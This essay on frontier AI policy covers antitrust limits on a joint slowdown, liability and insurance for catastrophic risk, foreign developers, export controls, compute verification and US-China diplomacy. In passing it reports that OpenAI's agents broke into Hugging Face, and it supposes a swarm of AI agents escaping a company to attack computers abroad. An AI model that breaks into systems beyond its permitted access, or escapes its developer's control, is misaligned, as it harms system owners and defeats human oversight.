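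Safety is a weaker defence than it sounds, because defendants have to justify an agreement by its benefits to competition. If a court does not condemn an agreement automatically, it applies the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making products better, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

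In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought it would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful, and left that judgement to Congress. Developers who want to slow down together make much the same argument when they blame competition for the danger.

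Courts are more tolerant of common technical standards, which can help customers by making products safer. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code. AI developers would face less antitrust risk if independent experts wrote their standards and if the standards did not exclude a rival's product without a technical reason.

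Applied to AI, these rules suggest roughly the following risks under American law:

| What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Very low |
| Several companies ask Congress to limit them all | Very low, because the law protects joint petitions to government |
| They share safety tests and reports of incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
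| They adopt a common safety standard | Moderate, and higher if the standard keeps products off the market |
| They agree to delay models or cap their training | High |
| They obey a law that limits them all | Very low |

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

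The companies have a strong reply if these public statements are the main evidence. Amodei's September essay asked for government action as well as cooperation between companies, and the law protects competitors who lobby together even when the regulation they want would benefit them. The subscribers would also have to show an injury, presumably that they paid the same price for models that improved more slowly. That may be difficult, because eleven days after they sued, OpenAI announced what Basu called a "sweeping slate" of new products.

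But public statements can be enough to get a case past its first stage. In 2015 passengers sued the four largest American airlines, alleging that they had kept fares high by limiting the number of seats. Part of the evidence was that executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline". A judge let the case go ahead in 2016, and Southwest and American later settled for $15 million and $45 million without admitting wrongdoing.

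The AI companies can similarly ask the judge to dismiss the subscribers' case before they have to hand over internal documents. A ruling on such a request within three months of filing would be unusually quick. Until the judge rules, even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise its executives not to talk to competitors about slowing down.

### Whether developers need a waiver

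Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press. Both can be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably already compare their methods for monitoring AI agents, but they would take a serious antitrust risk if they agreed to postpone their next models.

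OpenAI's public plans cover both kinds. Lehane wrote that the company would develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", and that monitoring was the most urgent place to start. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow down or stop. A private agreement among competitors to adopt such standards would be close to the kind that antitrust law treats most harshly.

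Government encouragement does not make an agreement legal. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore be a poor defence if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on a slowdown.

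If Congress, or an agency it has authorized, caps every developer's training, each company is obeying the law and doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. A state can also displace competition if it clearly adopts that policy and actively supervises it. A bill like California's SB 27 would be safer from antitrust challenges if state officials set the limits themselves instead of just approving limits the companies had negotiated.

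Congress could also protect a specific agreement. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar protection for AI companies could let them discuss safety tests and limits on training with officials present, but forbid them to discuss prices, wages or customers. It should expire unless officials renew it, so that the agreement does not become a permanent cartel.

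In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it easier to exchange safety information without giving a few powerful companies a special privilege. But guidance covers only what the government plans to do. It would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because private plaintiffs do not need the government's permission to sue. Companies that wanted to agree on a slowdown would need a statute.

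The government may also use antitrust law against an agreement it dislikes. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation within weeks, then closed it the following February without taking action. AI developers that reached an agreement with one administration could face a similar investigation under the next.

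### Why damages deter too little

Liability law can make a company pay for harm without a licensing system for its models. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. This works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, about the valuation Anthropic hoped for when it prepared to sell shares, and runs a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. At roughly $13 million a life, close to the figure American transport officials use to value safety improvements, the disaster would cost $13 trillion, so the expected harm is $130 billion. Lawyers would call the company judgment-proof because it could not pay damages that large. The most it can lose is its $2 trillion value, so its own expected loss is at most $20 billion. It would therefore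 refuse to spend $50 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger entirely, although society would gain a net $80 billion from it.

The victims would recover less than $2 trillion, because the company's market value would collapse after the disaster. They would also have to prove which model had caused their losses, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts. Damages should deter smaller accidents much better, because a company this large could pay the damages for a $1 billion accident many times over.

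The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example, the company can't pay for $11 trillion of the harm. If there were 100 such near misses for every disaster, the company would have to pay an additional $110 billion for each one. No one knows the real ratio of near misses to disasters. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and after a $100 million accident, $110 billion would be 1,100 times the compensation. Congress or a state might have to change the law before courts could use the idea much.

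### Why insurers avoid shared disasters

Requiring developers to buy insurance would make them pay for part of the danger in advance, but an insurer willing to cover them may be hard to find. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses, each worth $500,000 and each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. It expects ten fires and $5 million in claims a year. If the fires are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 500, so the insurer can set a sensible premium and keep a modest reserve.

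Now suppose the danger is a flood that has a 1% chance each year of destroying all 1,000 houses together. The average loss is still $5 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $500 million in a year with a flood. It has to hold a hundred times the average annual loss in reserve or risk bankruptcy. AI developers could be more like these houses, because a flaw in a method they all use could produce claims against all of them at once. There are also only a few developers, so an insurer could not spread the risk widely even if their failures were independent.

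The nuclear power industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each American plant buys as much private insurance as it can, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that level, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. This gives each owner a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. AI developers could likewise promise to cover one another's accidents, but five of them promising $50 billion each would cover less than 2% of the $13 trillion disaster.

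### What insurance could still do

An insurer can be useful even if it pays for only part of a disaster, because it has a reason to prevent accidents. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers in other industries have inspected their clients, left them to pay part of each loss, charged careless ones more, funded safety research and sometimes lobbied for stricter laws. But insurance also gives clients less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

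Insurers have often failed at this. Some have charged too little to win clients, while others have encouraged clients to fill in checklists or hide information that might help someone sue them. According to the study, insurance is likely to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Those victims, such as people killed in an epidemic engineered with AI, can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can.

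The study's summary of the problems at frontier developers lists the race for market share, safety research that helps competitors as much as the company paying for it, the industry's shared reputation and overconfident founders. These could lead even a company that could pay its damages to take too few precautions. The summary does not include inability to pay, the standard reason to require insurance, but the arithmetic above suggests that it is still a serious problem for the largest catastrophes.

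The study favours a single specialised insurer that covers a few leading developers, only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally this would be a mutual, owned by its clients. According to the study, such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government requires developers to buy the cover. Developers would not be allowed to meet this requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The study also favours rules that make the developer pay whether or not it was careless, or that direct all claims to it, so that the insurer knows whom to watch. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

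The premium alone would probably change little. If the mutual covered $100 billion of a disaster that had a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair premium would be about $1 billion. A developer that halved that chance would save $500 million a year in premiums, while the expected harm to society would fall by $65 billion. The mutual would have much more influence if it could refuse to insure a developer until the developer fixed a dangerous fault. If the law made insurance compulsory, that refusal would stop the developer's work.

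That power would belong to an insurer owned by the developer's competitors. They would have good reason to exclude a reckless company, because they would share the cost of its accidents, but they would also profit from excluding a safe one. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules when states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. A company that lost its insurance could therefore sue its rivals for conspiring to shut it down. Before making the insurance compulsory, a legislature would need to let someone independent of the developers review each refusal quickly enough that no company, safe or dangerous, could gain much from the delay.

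## Developers beyond a regulator's reach

Compulsory insurance, like a licence or a cap on computing power, works only on companies that a government can compel. If five companies build frontier models and a legislature has authority over only four, the fifth, based abroad, can carry on. It may even speed up because its competitors have slowed down, and it may take over some of the work that the law restricts, so a law that makes domestic developers safer could make the foreign one more dangerous.

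A developer such as DeepSeek trains its models in China, where an American regulator cannot inspect its computers or order it to stop. The regulator has influence only if the company wants something from the United States, such as customers or chips.

Downloadable weights are a separate problem, whether the developer is foreign or domestic. A government can forbid a domestic company to release a model's weights, but once weights are released, anyone can copy them, run them on rented computers and retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Officials can still act against businesses that host or use the copies, but they have to find those businesses first.

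A domestic company might also move its research to a country with weaker rules, or rent data centres there. Legislators can do more about this because the company will usually want to keep its domestic customers. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance claimed to have no headquarters, but in 2023 it pleaded guilty in an American court and agreed to pay $4.3 billion for serving American customers while breaking American rules against money laundering. A law on frontier AI could similarly apply to any company that sells models in the country, wherever it trains them.

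### When foreign risk cancels a national law

In the earlier invented example, five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a sector-wide risk of 9.6%. Suppose four of them are American and a new law halves their risk to 1% each. If the fifth, in another country, stays at 2%, the total falls to 5.9%. But the fifth may start skipping tests if it sees a chance to overtake the others.

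| Foreign developer's risk | Sector-wide risk |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 5.9% |
| 3% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 7.8% |
| 5.9% | 9.6%, the same as without the law |
| 8% | 11.6% |

If *q* is the foreign developer's new risk, the law stops lowering the total when:

(1 − *q*) × 0.99⁴ = 0.98⁵, which gives *q* ≈ 5.9%

The law lowers the risk from each of four companies by about one percentage point, so the fifth would have to add about four points to cancel the benefit. That would make it almost three times as dangerous as before. It might instead become safer, if it had been copying the American companies and now had less to copy. If its risk fell to 1.5%, the total risk would be 5.4%.

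The law's benefit is much easier to cancel if the foreign developer is already the most dangerous. Suppose the four American companies each start with a 1% risk and the foreign one with a 6% risk, for a total of 9.7%. Halving the American risks lowers the total only to 7.9%, and the foreign developer would cancel that reduction by adding less than two percentage points to its own risk.

A flaw in a method that every developer uses is even harder for one country to deal with, because if four of five companies fix it, the danger remains until the fifth does too. The four should therefore share the fix for free, even with a competitor they would rather see fail.

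### How long one country could act alone

China has the most capable developers outside American and European control. They disclose little about their risks, so most of the useful evidence is about how far behind they are. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors'. Parekh says the American lead was three to six months and has grown to nine.

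The table shows how long an American lead would last if American developers slowed down and Chinese developers kept advancing at the Americans' earlier pace. The 90-day wait in the earlier example cut developers to about four-fifths speed, since each model took 150 days instead of 120.

| Lead at the start | American work stops | Half speed | Four-fifths speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
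| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 45 months |

In each case, by the time the Chinese developers draw level, the slowdown has delayed American models by the length of the original lead. At half speed, for example, the Americans take 18 months to make nine months of progress, a delay of nine months. A country with a nine-month lead can therefore gain at most nine extra months without losing first place, however it spreads them out. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which on these assumptions is more than the United States could get by itself.

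The American lead also limits how long safeguards against misuse can work. If Chinese companies stay nine months behind and keep releasing their weights, models with the abilities of today's American ones will be free to download by about September 2027. Filters on the American models could delay a would-be bioterrorist until then. Governments would need to use that time to prepare other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

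Computing power gives some idea of whether the gap will close. In November, Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a comparison based on satellite images of cooling equipment. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Its operational chips are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which analysts use as a common unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

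One data centre is a poor measure of a whole country, but the gap in chip production is also large. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March. At the performance Cottier and Bye assume, together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has roughly 1.1 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

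But Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's capacity is nearly as large as that of Colossus 2, though many customers share it across many sites. China's rapid construction of power plants could narrow the gap further, as Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Electricity cannot replace missing chips, but it lets a country make up for less efficient chips by running more of them.

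The gap in computing power makes it unlikely that China will suddenly overtake the United States, so the United States probably has months to act alone, though not necessarily years. Chinese companies can rent more chips or find training methods that need fewer of them.

American companies could switch to Chinese models much sooner, within weeks of a law that made American ones scarcer or more expensive. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, describes cheap Chinese AI as a looming security risk.

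This shift would matter less for catastrophic risk than it first appears. A delivery company that moves its customer service to a Chinese model does not make a pandemic more likely. If it downloads the model for free, it also gives the developer little money to build its next model. The danger is greater if companies use the models to write software for power grids or to run agents with access to sensitive systems.

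The government could bar Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure, which would reduce the risk there. It could also support American open models. That would reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall the American weights either. Open models have influential American supporters. According to Willison, the leading laboratories except Anthropic signed a letter in favour of open models in July, and Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning them.

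### Conditions on market access

A government can require foreign developers to follow its rules as a condition of selling to its citizens. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) contrasts the EU's power to shape markets with the UK's more limited leverage.

A government could avoid inspecting every foreign developer by admitting AI models only from countries that examine their developers to an equivalent standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration does something similar with airlines, judging whether other countries' regulators meet international standards. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's did not, and it stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until Mexico had fixed the problems in September 2023.

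Some developers will prefer to leave a market rather than meet the conditions for access. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. European customers lost access, but Meta could still develop the model and sell its services elsewhere. Conditions on market access also don't cover models that a foreign developer uses only for its own research, and freely available weights often have no seller for the government to exclude.

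### Export controls

Export controls on chips can slow a foreign developer that doesn't seek American customers. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to The Next Web. It loosened them in January 2026, when it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of refusing them by default.

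Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres just outside China, and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parekh reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to block all three. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of distillation on an industrial scale, but also said that they could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models.

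In the five-developer example, export controls would help keep the foreign company below the 5.9% at which it cancels out the domestic law's effect, but only by slowing the company down. A company with too few chips may use fewer of them for safety tests, and controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that American officials cannot influence. If China succeeds, the United States will have lost one of its best means of bargaining.

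Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This would be difficult because the United States would be asking China to slow down and admit inspectors while denying it the chips it wants most. The US government could instead offer China some chips in return for inspections, although China might take them and later expel the inspectors. The two governments kept chip controls out of their September talks on AI, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

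### Checking how a foreign country uses its computers

A joint limit would require a way to verify compliance, which Amodei acknowledges is a serious challenge. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but estimates of computing power based on them are too imprecise to enforce a cap. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a country could have almost four times as much computing power as the low end of the range without being detected. The images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

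Inspectors would have to look at the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights it is processing. The developer would keep records of its training runs, which inspectors could use to check that the saved weights came from permitted work.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of a country's declared chips. If the country secretly used 1% of them for forbidden training, inspectors who examined 459 would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that was misused. But these checks cannot find undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory. The United States could help them track Nvidia's chips, but they would need China's cooperation to track Huawei's.

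### The US-China incident channel

Diplomacy between the United States and China has started with much less ambitious steps. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20 that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence."

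*Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence".

The governments had also not publicly agreed on what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By November 17 neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to tell each other about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

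A communication channel also doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. Less urgent talks can run into trouble when the two sides send people with different expertise. At a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch.

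Even a good incident channel between the United States and China would not limit what any developer does. It could help the two countries respond if a swarm of AI agents escaped from a company in one and began attacking computers in the other, because the victims might otherwise assume that a government had ordered the attack. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue might eventually lead both countries to assess models in the same way, which would give them part of a common examination.

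### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
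2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Independent checks would be the most useful of the four aims against a sector-wide danger, particularly if every country used the same test. None of them limits how powerful a model may be or how fast it may improve. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer could reduce risk even without a treaty if it helped a foreign developer find a flaw that other developers shared.

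Britain cannot impose the compact. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Britain's 2023 summit. But the United States has since asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The text from a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, reproduced in G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity and industrial growth.

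Burnham could avoid part of the American objection by leaving enforcement to each country. Governments would promise to run the same examination and publish the results, and no international body would have power over an American company. Britain might make a more convincing case if it had such a law itself, but according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation.

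### The employees' letter

Many people who build frontier models also want governments to prepare for a joint slowdown. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading American developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter later reached 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

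Nolan (2026) makes clear in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, and were not asking anyone to slow down immediately. This made the letter easier to sign, and OpenAI endorsed its aim as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that unless companies and governments lay the groundwork early, they may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods. For example, if a government waited for an emergency before introducing inspection tools, millions of chips would already be in use without them.

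The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that people at several American companies take the problem seriously, but it gives little indication of whether their Chinese counterparts would agree.

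### Whether restraint by one country defeats itself

Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks doing so would help China catch up. Amodei favours slowing down but rejects a full pause, partly for a similar reason. On this view, a country that restrains its own developers loses its influence over how AI develops and gains little safety, because less careful developers will soon build the same systems.

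The five-developer example supports the opposite view, at least while the most dangerous work happens in one country. The domestic law lowered the total risk from 9.6% to 5.9%, and the foreign developer would have to become nearly three times as dangerous to cancel that reduction. Some safety rules also slow foreign rivals. Requiring American companies to protect their models better against theft and distillation would reduce the risk at home and give Chinese developers less to copy.

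People disagree partly about whether a catastrophe or an authoritarian state winning the race would be worse. Someone might consider the authoritarian victory half as bad. If the foreign developer does not respond to the law, the law reduces the risk of catastrophe by 3.7 percentage points, so this person should still support it unless it makes an authoritarian victory at least 7.4 points more likely. If the foreign developer's risk doubles to 4%, the reduction shrinks to 1.8 points and the threshold falls to about 3.7 points. Both thresholds are half as large for someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad.

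National rules can also make a treaty easier to reach. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. By 1986 American producers expected further domestic limits and supported international ones, which would also apply to their foreign competitors. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the next year. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. American AI companies that already had to accept inspections would have a similar reason to want Chinese companies to face them too.

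If one country restrains itself first, others may not follow. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. President Kennedy had more success in June 1963, when he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later, though they had been negotiating for years and could detect atmospheric tests from a distance.

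An American law could make its speed limits conditional in the same way. Officials might review the country's lead over foreign developers every three months and relax the limits if a less careful developer was about to catch up. They would need to keep the examinations and protections against theft in force, because a close race would give companies more reason to cut corners and foreign spies more reason to steal.
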